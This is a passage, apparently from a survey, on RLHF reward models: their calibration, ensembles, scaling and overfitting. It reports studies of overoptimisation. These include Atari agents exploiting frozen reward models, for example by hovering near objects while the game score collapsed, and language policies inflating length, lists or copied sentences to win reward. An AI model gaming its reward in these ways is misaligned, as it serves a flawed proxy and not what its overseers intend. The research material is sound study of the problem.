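But one temperature may not suit every kind of prompt. Suppose that when the gap is 2, people agree with the model on 95% of pairs for mathematics questions and 81% for poems. If half the pairs are of each kind, overall agreement is 88%, as the gap predicts. The ECE is then zero, even though the model is underconfident about mathematics and overconfident about poems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey, lists this dependence on the prompt among the open problems in calibrating reward models. It adds that scores drift as the policy improves, so a correction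 fitted early in training stops being valid.

*InfAlign* (2024) found a related problem in a reward model trained on comparisons of helpfulness. It sampled 100 responses to each of 10 prompts and checked whether each response's score matched its rank among the 100. For most prompts the scores were far from the ranks, and the size of the error varied between prompts. This is a stricter test of calibration, because a model can predict pairwise preferences well without its scores matching these ranks.

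The scale of the scores also affects policy training. In the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the score appears only as $r/\beta$, so doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving the penalty's strength $\beta$. An overconfident reward model therefore lets the policy move further from its starting point than a well-calibrated one that ranks responses the same way.

### The 10% error term

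Christiano and colleagues changed the Bradley–Terry formula to allow for careless labels. They assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is. If $P$ is the usual Bradley–Terry probability, the prediction becomes

$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.05$$

Assuming that 10% of answers are random turns an 88% prediction into 84% and keeps every prediction between 5% and 95%. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so the assumption amounts to mistakes on 5% of comparisons, at the low end of the 5% to 10% that Ibarz and colleagues later measured.

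The main benefit is that one bad label can't do much damage. Suppose the network scores one clip 10 points above another and a person picks the lower-scoring one by accident. Under the plain formula, the loss is about 10, and its gradient pulls the two scores together at nearly full strength. With the error term, the loss is about 3 and the gradient is over 1,000 times smaller, so the label has almost no effect on training. The drawback is that a correct label also has almost no effect when the network has badly misjudged the person's preference.

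The simulated labellers in the same experiments never made mistakes, so the term made the model underconfident by at least 5 points on any kind of pair that it always ranked correctly. Christiano and colleagues judged their reward models by how well the policies performed and did not report a calibration error.

Researchers who work with language models usually leave out the term for a fixed labeller error rate. *RewardUQ* uses the plain Bradley–Terry loss, and Eisenstein and colleagues used the same loss with a small penalty, described below. A fixed error rate fits language less well because much of the disagreement between labellers comes from pairs that are hard to judge, and the Bradley–Terry model already allows for that by predicting probabilities near 50%.

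### Choosing what to label

The control researchers also wanted to know which labels would improve the network most. A prediction of 50% doesn't identify them, because people may be split over the pair or the network may not have learned enough to judge it. More labels reduce only the second kind of uncertainty, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty.

An ensemble can help to distinguish pairs that are toss-ups from pairs on which the reward networks disagree. Three networks might put the probability that a person prefers the first item in a pair at 90%, 50% and 10%, or all three might put it at 50%. The average is 50% either way, but the networks disagree only in the first case. Christiano and colleagues trained three networks, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and sent people the pairs on which the three predictions varied most.

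Choosing comparison pairs by how much an ensemble of reward networks disagrees about them has had mixed results. Christiano and colleagues called the method a crude approximation and found that it did worse than random selection on some tasks. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimated that it helped on about three-quarters of tasks. Ibarz and colleagues tried it on Atari in 2018 and found that it was no better than random selection and slowed updates to the reward model, so they went back to a single network and random pairs.

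One possible reason is that three networks give only a rough estimate of disagreement. Pairs with high disagreement may also be strange, hard for people to judge, or provide little information about good play. Christiano and colleagues would have preferred to choose pairs by how much each answer was expected to improve the result, which is harder to calculate.

Control researchers are still working on the problem. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares five methods, each with both random and chosen queries, and measures both accuracy and calibration. The two methods with the lowest calibration errors were PreferenceEKF, which the paper introduces, and LLMCMC. Every pair in the dataset lists the preferred clip second, so the calibration diagrams cover only half of the probability range, and the calibration errors may not be comparable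 with those in *RewardUQ*.

### How well calibrated language reward models are

Language reward models can be very well calibrated on data like their training data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues trained reward models on conversations between crowdworkers and Anthropic's chat models. They held out 35% of the comparisons for the calibration test and plotted accuracy against the gap between the two responses' scores. A reward model trained only on helpfulness followed the Bradley–Terry curve closely. One trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident, meaning that people agreed with it a little more often than it predicted.

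Showing that accuracy rises with the score gap is easier than showing that the probabilities are right. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the earlier work on summarising Reddit posts and found that its reward models were more accurate when the gap was larger. That pattern would also appear if every score were twice as large as it should be.

Calibration got worse at high scores. Bai and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training comparisons between very good responses, which a policy produces after a lot of training. They then collected new comparisons from their latest policies roughly every week. Even the final reward model, trained on all of this data, ranked 74% of pairs from the original chat model correctly but only 67% of pairs from the trained policies. Accuracy can fall without calibration getting worse, since two good responses are also likely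 to have similar scores. But when crowdworkers compared the policies directly, their choices did not match the rates that the scores predicted.

The reward models made confident mistakes on some unfamiliar responses. In one test pair, a user asked how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant admitted that it didn't know, and in the other it gave a detailed explanation with errors, including a total of 270 electors. The reward models strongly preferred the detailed response. Anthropic's researchers had written both responses by hand, while the training data contained only text from language models.

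Reward models can stay well calibrated on text from a new source. Gleave and Irving trained models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 93,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on summaries of both Reddit posts and news articles. They describe the models as well calibrated overall, and calibration improved with more data and more parameters. But the shift was mild, since the 417-million-parameter model was almost as accurate on news pairs (about 61%) as on Reddit pairs (about 62%).

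*RewardUQ* reports more recent figures for reward models trained from Qwen3 and Skywork-Reward-V2. It keeps only settings with an ECE of at most 5 points on held-out comparisons from the training source. On RewardBench, whose pairs come from elsewhere, the ECE usually stayed below 10 points. The error can therefore grow on new data, but these figures are upper limits, so the true increase may be small.

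*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports larger differences on the same benchmark. Its models predict a probability for each quality level instead of a single score.

| Model, all with 32 billion parameters | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 baseline | 69.6% | 26.7 points |
| Trained to predict levels of quality | 81.0% | 10.6 points |
| The same, with an extra fine-tuning method | 90.9% | 5.2 points |

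These errors measure whether the model put single responses in the right tier (bad, normal or good), so they aren't directly comparable with those in *RewardUQ*. The better-calibrated models were also much more accurate, and the table doesn't separate the two improvements.

None of these studies compares a pretrained reward model with the same architecture trained from random weights. *RewardUQ* comes closest, but both of its starting points are pretrained, one an ordinary Qwen3 model and the other a Qwen3 model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. It is therefore unknown whether pretraining itself improves calibration. A pretrained model might be better calibrated because it needs fewer passes through the labels and so memorises less, but nobody has isolated that effect.

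### Ensembles that share a pretrained start

In the control experiments, each network in an ensemble started from different random weights and learned its own features. Language researchers usually copy one pretrained model several times and give each copy a new reward head, so the copies differ only in the head's random initial weights and in the order or selection of the training data. If the pretrained features they share are misleading, every copy is likely to be wrong in the same way.

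Gleave and Irving tested whether such an ensemble could help choose useful comparisons to label. They allowed 4,096 labels from the Reddit data. At each step, they drew 16 pairs at random and obtained a label for the most promising one. They tried three ways of choosing, including the variance method from the control experiments. None did significantly better than random choice.

Researchers tested whether the members of a reward model ensemble disagree most where the ensemble's predictions are least accurate. This required a true preference probability for each pair, so they trained one reward model on all the human labels, treated its probabilities as the truth, and used it to label data for new ensembles. The rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was only 0.25 with three members, and never exceeded 0.36, even with 42.

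The average predictions were still well calibrated. This is possible because calibration depends on how often predictions are right across many pairs, while choosing queries requires knowing which predictions are wrong for lack of data.

Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. This can't be the only reason query selection fails, since Ibarz and colleagues trained their networks from scratch and also found no benefit. Summarizing Reddit posts may also be a narrow enough task that a random sample covers it well.

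### Varying the pretraining as well

Eisenstein and colleagues tested the suspicion with the T5 reward models described earlier, 25 of each size. Two of the 3-billion-parameter models agreed on the best of 16 summaries 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they didn't. Random picks would agree about 6% of the time.

They also measured how much a reward model overrates its own choices. They had each model pick the best of 64 summaries, then asked the other models to score the winner. For the 3-billion-parameter models, the average scores were:

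| Who scored the chosen summary | Average score |
|---|---|
| The model that chose it | 2.88 |
| Models from the same pretraining run | 2.63 |
| Models from other pretraining runs | 2.35 |

If reward models from other pretraining runs give the most accurate scores, the model used for selection overestimated reward by 0.53. Comparing it with models that shared its pretraining revealed an overestimate of only 0.25, just under half as much. With 220-million-parameter models, the same comparison revealed about a quarter of the overestimate. An ensemble built on one pretrained model therefore misses much of the error it is meant to detect.

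Ensembles still helped, and they helped more when pretraining varied among their members. The next table shows how often the best of 64 summaries, chosen by the average score of five reward models, beat a single summary sampled from the policy without selection. A larger reward model's scores determined which summary won.

| Size of each reward model | One reward model | Five from the same pretraining run | Five from different runs |
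|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the models it judged, so it may have shared some of their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues repeated the test for the largest models with Google's PaLM 2, which had not been trained on those comparisons, and ensembles again beat single reward models. The differences were smaller for a chat assistant. With 3-billion-parameter reward models and 32 responses to choose from, the three win rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

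Averaging reward models is difficult because adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss. If one model scores two responses 5 and 4 and another scores them −5 and −6, the models agree completely about the preference, but their scores for each response differ by 10 points, so the measured disagreement is meaningless. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty on $(r(\text{chosen}) + r(\text{rejected}))^2$, which keeps the scores of each pair centred near zero.

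### Mistakes that every member makes

Varying the pretraining seed doesn't remove errors that come from the preference comparisons. In the chat assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses contained a list. After Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies on the reward models, the share rose to about 50% for policies trained on three of the ensemble's five members, and for the policy trained on the whole ensemble. Policies trained to summarise produced summaries twice as long as before and copied longer passages from the original post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries, but the policies' summaries were far longer than the average summary people had preferred.

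Disagreement among reward models gives little warning when they share a bias. Suppose three models have learned to add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for each unit of length. For a response 10 units long, they add 9, 10 and 11. They disagree more than they did about short responses, but even the lowest score has gone up, so a policy trained on that score still earns more reward by writing more. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected examples, but can underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

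Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, were more optimistic. Their five reward models came from one pretrained model and differed only in the reward head's random seed and the order of the data. They tested three ways of combining the scores. The example below compares a response that one model scores far too high with one to which all five give the same score.

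| Rule | Scores 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | Scores 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Lowest score | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Average minus half the variance | 1.0 | 2.5 |

The average favours the response with the suspicious 7, while both cautious rules favour the other one.

The team replaced human labellers with a 7-billion-parameter reward model so that they could measure true quality exactly. In some experiments, they also reversed 25% of the labels to imitate human disagreement. They then used reward models with 44 million parameters to choose the best of up to 12,500 responses. Compared with a single reward model, ensembles improved the final quality by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores eventually led to overoptimisation, in which true quality falls while the score rises, but the two cautious rules did not.

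When the team trained a policy with reinforcement learning instead, the cautious ensemble rules reduced overoptimisation on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to prevent it, which noticeably reduced the policy's performance. An ensemble of four or five reward models gave most of the benefit.

The type of label error probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, so the noise did not favour any kind of response. The ensemble members could fit this noise differently, and their disagreement exposed some of the resulting mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons, which contain consistent tendencies such as a slight preference for longer summaries. Every member learns these tendencies, so no rule for combining their scores can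 remove them.

### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Pretraining five language models is too expensive for most researchers, and even fine-tuning five copies takes five times the memory of one. *RewardUQ* compares four cheaper methods:

- An ensemble of 20 small heads on one frozen base model.
- An ensemble of eight low-rank adapters, each with its own head.
- A single implicit reward model, run 20 times with different parts of its final embedding switched off at random.
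- A single linear head with a formula for its uncertainty, known as a Bayesian last layer.

On GPT-2's embedding of 1,280 numbers, a small head with two layers of 128 units would have about 181,000 weights. Twenty of these heads would add only 3.6 million weights, less than 0.5% of the model's 774 million. But they all receive the same embedding, so differences between their scores can't reflect anything that the base model fails to represent. Each adapter can change the embedding separately, which allows more variety but takes more compute.

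A Bayesian last layer needs no ensemble. It treats the head's weights as uncertain and calculates how tightly the labelled pairs constrain them. If $z$ is a response's embedding, the uncertainty of its score is

$$u = \sqrt{z^{\top} H^{-1} z}, \qquad H = \sum_i \Delta z_i\,\Delta z_i^{\top} + \lambda I$$

Here $\Delta z_i$ is the difference between the two embeddings in comparison $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the prior toward small weights. Suppose there are only two features, cheerfulness and politeness, and $\lambda$ is 1. In 100 labelled pairs, the responses differ by 1 in cheerfulness and never in politeness. The diagonal entries of $H$ are then 101 for cheerfulness and 1 for politeness. A response with one unit of cheerfulness has an uncertainty of $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1, while one with a unit of politeness has an uncertainty of 1, because the labels contain no information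 about politeness.

*RewardUQ* turns these uncertainties into a range for each score, and then into a range for the probability. If the scores are 1.5 and 0.5 and each could be off by 0.2, the gap lies between 0.6 and 1.4, and the probability between 65% and 80%. The true frequency should fall inside this range. A very wide range would always pass that test, so *RewardUQ* also adds credit for confident correct predictions and subtracts it for confident wrong ones.

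In most settings, the errors in these ranges stayed below 4 points. The Bayesian last layer had the best overall score in most cases, but the 20 small heads did better on one of the three training datasets. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Both methods that freeze the base model did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, and fell behind the other two methods when it was an ordinary Qwen3 model. Larger models gained less than their accuracy would suggest, because they were more often confident when wrong.

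*RewardUQ* did not train policies on any of these models. Its results therefore show how well the methods flag uncertain comparisons in a fixed benchmark, which contains few of the extreme responses that a policy learns to write.

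## Whether a larger reward model is better

A large network trained from scratch on only a few thousand labels is likely to overfit. The standard advice is to use a small network and regularise it, as the control researchers did. Ziegler and colleagues instead took a pretrained network thousands of times larger and fine-tuned it on a similar number of labels.

### What the control researchers tested

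Christiano and colleagues tested six changes to their method, including removing the L2 penalty, but none changed the size of the network. They therefore assumed that a small network was best without testing it.

The assumption was sensible because their training schedule made memorisation easy. The Atari reward model processed about one label for every 10 steps the policy took. Over a run of 50 million steps, it therefore processed about 5 million, an average of about 900 passes over each of the 5,500 labels. The number of passes varied because the software kept only the latest 3,000 labels in use.

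In 2022, Tien and colleagues varied the size of the reward network on simulated robot tasks such as reaching and feeding, and tuned the training settings for each size. With 780 comparisons, larger networks tended to produce worse policies. With 52,326 comparisons, policies improved steadily with network size only on the feeding task. In another case, a somewhat larger network helped, but the largest did worse than the smallest.

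They also measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, using a distance that ignores differences that don't change which policy is best. Compared with a network with layers of 128 and 64 units, one with three layers of 256 units was closer to the true reward on the kind of behaviour that the labels covered, but much further from it on the states that policies visited during reinforcement learning. Testing on held-out comparisons from the original data could therefore have led to choosing the wrong network.

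Other evidence from control tasks is more limited. In *Argumentative Reward Learning* (2022), a reward model trained on 100 human preferences overfitted and gave high reward for moving down near the starting point. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) varied the size of a reward network that learned from expert behaviour instead of comparisons. Halving the width of its two 256-unit layers lowered the policy's average return only from 4,170 to 4,110, while shrinking the policy network lowered it much more. A small reward network was enough for that task, but the experiment did not test whether a larger one would have overfitted.

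### Why counting parameters misleads

The ratio of labels to parameters was already low in the control experiments, and it fell by a factor of more than 10,000 in the first language experiments.

| Reward model | Labels | Parameters | Labels per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 2017 | 700 | 5,185 | 0.14 |
| Atari, 2017 | 5,500 | 64,513 | 0.09 |
| GPT-2 for a style task, 2019 | 5,000 | 774 million | 0.000006 |

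Ziegler and colleagues trained a working reward model from GPT-2 with only one label for every 155,000 parameters. They turned dropout off and made one pass through the labels. This suggests that the ratio of parameters to labels doesn't determine overfitting, since GPT-2 would then have needed far stronger safeguards than the Atari network.

A parameter count reflects everything a network could compute with any possible weights. Fine-tuning starts from one particular set of weights and usually stops close by, so a better measure is how many independent adjustments the new task requires. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, estimated this number for several pretrained text models. They replaced ordinary fine-tuning with

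$$\theta = \theta_0 + P z$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the pretrained weights, $z$ is a short list of $d$ numbers that start at zero, and $P$ is a fixed random matrix. Training changes only $z$. Changing one number in $z$ moves all the weights along one random direction, so with $d = 200$ the model can move in only 200 directions, however many weights it has. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ at which training reaches 90% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning.

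The table gives results for two tasks, deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. These figures come from a version of the method that also learns how strongly to adjust each layer, and they include those extra learned values.

| Pretrained model | Paraphrases, 3,700 examples | Matching questions, 363,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
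| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million weights, so the paraphrase task supplies only about 0.00001 examples per weight. But the data is plentiful relative to the 207 numbers that training needs to find, with about 18 examples for each.

Pretraining seems to be why the intrinsic dimension is so small. Aghajanyan and colleagues pretrained a RoBERTa-Base model from random weights and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks as pretraining progressed. It fell steadily, although pretraining did not include the tasks' training data. Larger pretrained models also tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions. A larger model would therefore need fewer adjustments to learn the same task, which is the opposite of the usual worry about size. However, the models in that comparison also differed in how they were pretrained.

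For a model trained in this restricted way on $m$ examples, the gap between its error on new data and its error on the training data is at most of order

$$\sqrt{d/m}$$

This bound has the same form as the earlier one for reward heads. Ignoring constants, it is 0.24 for RoBERTa-Large on paraphrases. Replacing $d$ with the full 355 million weights gives 310, which tells us nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1.

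The explanation has gaps. The bound applies only to training within the random subspace, and nobody had proved that ordinary fine-tuning stays in such a small space. The 90% threshold is also lenient. A model that reaches 85% accuracy with full fine-tuning needs only 76.5% to pass, and guessing on a two-way question gives at least 50%. Neither task in the table involves preferences. But the result fits the evidence that low-rank adapters can train reward models about as well as full training.

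The training procedure also limits overfitting. Ziegler and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which normally moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in each update. At a rate of $1.77 \times 10^{-5}$, 625 updates can move any weight by only about 0.011. The model also made a single pass through the data, so it scored each comparison before training on it. Memorising a label therefore could not lower the training loss later, as it could for an Atari network that trained on the same label hundreds of times. These experiments don't show how much of the benefit came from pretraining, small updates or the single pass.

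### Size and data in the early language work

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on held-out pairs by about 1.1%, and doubling model size raised it by about 1.8%. At those rates, doubling model size improved accuracy about as much as tripling the number of comparisons, and the full dataset had already taken thousands of hours to label. With all the data, the 6.7-billion-parameter model approached the accuracy of a single person.

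The larger model also did better on material unlike its training data, where the larger control network had done worse. On summaries of news articles, a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters agreed with labellers 62.4% of the time and one with 6.7 billion agreed 66.5% of the time, close to the 66.9% rate at which labellers agreed with one another. When the researchers edited summaries to swap who did what, the smaller model scored the original higher in 92.9% of cases and the larger one in 97.2%. But these were all ordinary summaries or small edits of them, a milder test than the states Tien's policies reached.

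Two years later, a different dataset gave a different exchange rate between size and data. For reward models trained on conversations about helpfulness, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* fitted the formula

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 0.72 + 0.007 \log\frac{P}{10^{11}} + 0.015 \log\frac{D}{80{,}000}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of comparisons. Here doubling the data helps about twice as much as doubling the model. One possible reason is that open-ended conversations vary more than Reddit summaries, so each new batch of labels has more to add. The same researchers also trained on Stiennon's summaries and saw a sharp change in behaviour between models with a few hundred million parameters and those with a few billion, which no simple formula fitted. Neither exchange rate is therefore a general rule.

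Larger reward models can bring practical problems even when they are more accurate. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained policies with up to 175 billion parameters but used a single 6-billion-parameter reward model for all of them. Reward models with 175 billion parameters could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but their training was less stable. This made them less suitable as the starting point for the value function, a second network that predicts how much reward the policy will get. Using a reward model and a value function of that size would also have greatly increased the compute needed to train the policy.

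The 6-billion-parameter models trained reliably over a wide range of learning rates and led to equally good policies in preliminary experiments. Using one reward model for every policy also made it easier to see the effect of the policy's own size.

### Small models that beat larger ones

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) showed in *Skywork-Reward-V2* how far better data could make up for smaller size. They trained eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, using the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. Seven of them used the same 26 million comparisons, and the eighth also used pairs whose labels the team had reversed. The table compares five of the seven with INF-ORM, the best earlier open model in their tests. The average covers seven benchmarks.

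| Reward model | Average | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | Several equally good answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 70.9 | 90.3 | 54.8 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 75.2 | 93.0 | 59.7 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 77.8 | 92.1 | 67.9 | 67.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 79.3 | 91.9 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 85.8 | 97.0 | 86.5 | 81.2 |
| INF-ORM, 70 billion | 73.8 | 92.1 | 54.0 | 86.2 |

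The 1.7-billion-parameter model had a higher average score than a model 40 times its size, although it scored lower on both versions of RewardBench. But among the four Qwen3 models, which were trained on the same data, the average score rose with every increase in size. Size made almost no difference on the easy part of RM-Bench. On the hard part, where a response's style can mislead the reward model, the largest Qwen3 model scored 15 points higher than the smallest. A benchmark with many easy pairs can therefore hide most of the benefit of a larger model.

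The choice of base model also mattered. At 8 billion parameters, Llama scored 6.5 points higher than Qwen3, while increasing Qwen3 from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters added only 4.1 points.

Liu and colleagues attribute most of their success to selecting data carefully. They started with 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets. People checked a small portion using search engines and other tools, and language models then labelled similar pairs, using the human-checked ones as examples. The team looked especially for pairs like those the current reward model got wrong. In an early version of the project, 290,000 selected comparisons were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to outperform the best earlier 70-billion-parameter one. Adding 12 million unselected comparisons did not improve on the model they started with.

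None of this shows that a 70-billion-parameter model would do worse on the same data. Liu and colleagues expect larger base models to gain more, but left them out because of the cost of training and using them.

The same pattern appears in other recent work. The code reward models in *CodeScaler* (2026) improved as they grew from 1.7 to 4 to 8 billion parameters, and policies trained with them averaged 35.4, 37.2 and 38.6 on coding benchmarks. Policies trained with an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model that was not specialised in code averaged only 29.3, lower than those trained with the smallest *CodeScaler* model. The generative reward models in *R3* (2025) also improved with size, but the 4-billion-parameter version beat another group's 32-billion-parameter judge on yes-or-no questions. A 14-billion-parameter model from *RM-R1* (2025) scored higher on average than earlier models with 70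 billion and 340 billion parameters.

*Tiny Reward Models* found that models with 400 million parameters were competitive with models over 175 times larger on reasoning and safety, but were weaker at judging conversation.

In each of these cases where a small model beat a large one, the training data or method also differed. When researchers vary only the size, the larger model usually does better. Larger models also help when their scores are used to train a policy, as *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* found benefits from judges larger than the policy they trained.

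The clearest exception is in predicting subjective preferences. Wang and colleagues found that larger models had no consistent advantage on tests of these preferences, and that more forum votes did not improve predictions at any model size. On tests of knowledge, mathematics and code, however, the larger models improved on more benchmarks than the smaller ones did.

Extra comparisons also bring diminishing returns, and a larger model does not obviously change this. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The improvement a policy could get from the scores grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, as long as the policy could move far enough from its starting point. Going from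 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 11%. The same kind of curve fitted all three sizes, with and without noise in the labels.

### Where pretrained models still overfit

Pretrained reward models can overfit when trained repeatedly on the same data. Ouyang's 6-billion-parameter model overfitted quickly when trained for several passes through the comparisons, and its loss on held-out data clearly got worse. It also overfitted in a single pass when the team shuffled all the comparisons together. Labellers had ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 comparisons, with each response appearing in eight of them, so the model could train on the same response at up to eight separate points in one pass. Putting all the comparisons for a prompt into the same update fixed this and greatly improved accuracy on held-out pairs.

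Nearly half of Malik and colleagues' best reward models used a second pass over the training data, so a second pass is not always harmful. The safe number of passes depends on the data and the training settings, so developers have to check it on held-out comparisons.

Noisy labels give a model more to memorise. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other 72% of the time. If each comparison has one answer that most labellers would give, and labellers miss it independently and equally often, then about 17% of the labels are wrong. A reward model that reproduces all its training labels must have memorised these errors.

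Stiennon's team found that low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but leaving them out made the reward model less accurate. Taking the majority vote of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually preferred to spend its budget on labelling more comparisons once each. Liu's team, in contrast, gained a lot from selecting its data. One likely reason is that Stiennon's labellers had training and regular feedback, so many of their mistakes were close to random and partly cancelled out. Public datasets from dozens of sources can contain the same mistake many times.

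A large model trained on a narrow dataset can also learn a rule that works only on that dataset. About two-thirds of the Reddit posts in Stiennon's study were about relationships, yet the reward models did well on news articles, so the narrow subject matter did little visible harm. The models' bias towards longer summaries was a clearer problem. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time.

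The range of labellers in the training data also affects accuracy. Ouyang's team divided its labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four, and tested them on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for labellers in the training groups and 69.6% for those in the held-out group. The drop was small, but all the labellers were hired through the same process and given the same instructions.

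## Training a policy against each kind of reward model

Training a policy usually tests a reward model harder than held-out pairs do, because training also makes responses that the reward model overrates more likely. In the Atari experiments, researchers dealt with this mainly by collecting new labels while the policy trained. Researchers training language models have more often frozen the reward model and kept the policy close to its pretrained starting point.

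### How optimisation finds the errors

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the reward model picks one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A reward model with 12 million parameters picked the answer, and one with 6 billion parameters supplied the "true" score in place of human judgement.

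| Responses to choose from | Answer picked | Small model's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

When choosing from 10 responses, the small model picked the standard answer. When choosing from 100, it picked one that it scored much higher but the large model scored much lower. Results for a single question are erratic, but averaged over many questions, the true score rises smoothly and then falls as the number of responses grows.

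Part of the problem is ordinary noise. Suppose a response's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow bell curves. The share of any gain in score that is real is then

$$\frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

If the variance of the errors is a third of the variance of quality, three-quarters of the gain in score is a gain in quality. Noise of this kind makes the scores overstate quality, but picking higher scores still improves quality on average.

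The quality of a policy's answers falls when they move outside the range that the labels covered. For example, a reward model that has learned to favour length will keep rewarding longer answers past the point where extra length helps. Gao and colleagues expect errors of this kind to cause most of the eventual decline.

### Frozen rewards in Atari

To test the value of collecting labels during training, Christiano and colleagues collected the same number of simulated labels all at the start. Without clips from later in training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. It probably didn't learn to win points because an unskilled player loses many and wins few, so the early clips contained little information about winning.

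Ibarz and colleagues ran a harder test, using reward models that had already worked. For each of nine games, they froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, even though it had a finished reward model from the first step, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In those three, the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

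One weakness was that the learned rewards matched the game's points less closely over short stretches of play. If a reward model gives reward slightly before the player picks up an object, an agent can collect reward by hovering next to the object.

This kind of loophole closes when people or software keep labelling clips during training. When the agent's new trick appears in a clip, the labeller prefers the other clip, and the next version of the reward model scores the trick lower. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in the game score during ordinary training, especially with noisy labels, but they found lasting exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

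Their test changed two things at once, since it froze the reward model and also started with a new agent. Later work by McKinney and colleagues showed that a new agent can fail simply because the labels no longer cover beginners' mistakes. Exploitation of the reward model is still the better explanation here, because these agents earned a lot of predicted reward and an agent that lacked guidance would have earned little.

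### Frozen rewards in language

Ziegler and colleagues made the same comparison for text. "Offline" labels covered only the original language model's output, while "online" labels also covered the policy's output as it trained. The table shows how often labellers preferred the online policy.

| Task | Labels for each policy | Online policy preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful continuation | 5,000 | 50% |
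| Vivid description | 5,000 | 52% |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 60,000 | 64% |
| Summaries of news articles | 60,000 | 65% |

New labels made no real difference for style, but they seemed to help with summaries. The original GPT-2 probably wrote plenty of cheerful continuations for people to choose from. But only 6 of the 30 summaries checked in each dataset were accurate, so offline labels gave the reward model few accurate summaries to learn from. However, Ziegler's team warned that the gap in ROUGE scores between the online and offline policies could be largely noise.

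Even the offline summariser did not collapse as the Atari agents had. The more serious problem was that the online policy copied whole sentences, as described earlier, 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news articles. Copying made the summaries accurate (26 of 30 for Reddit posts and 29 of 30 for articles), and labellers preferred them to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of articles. New labels can't fix the copying if labellers reward it.

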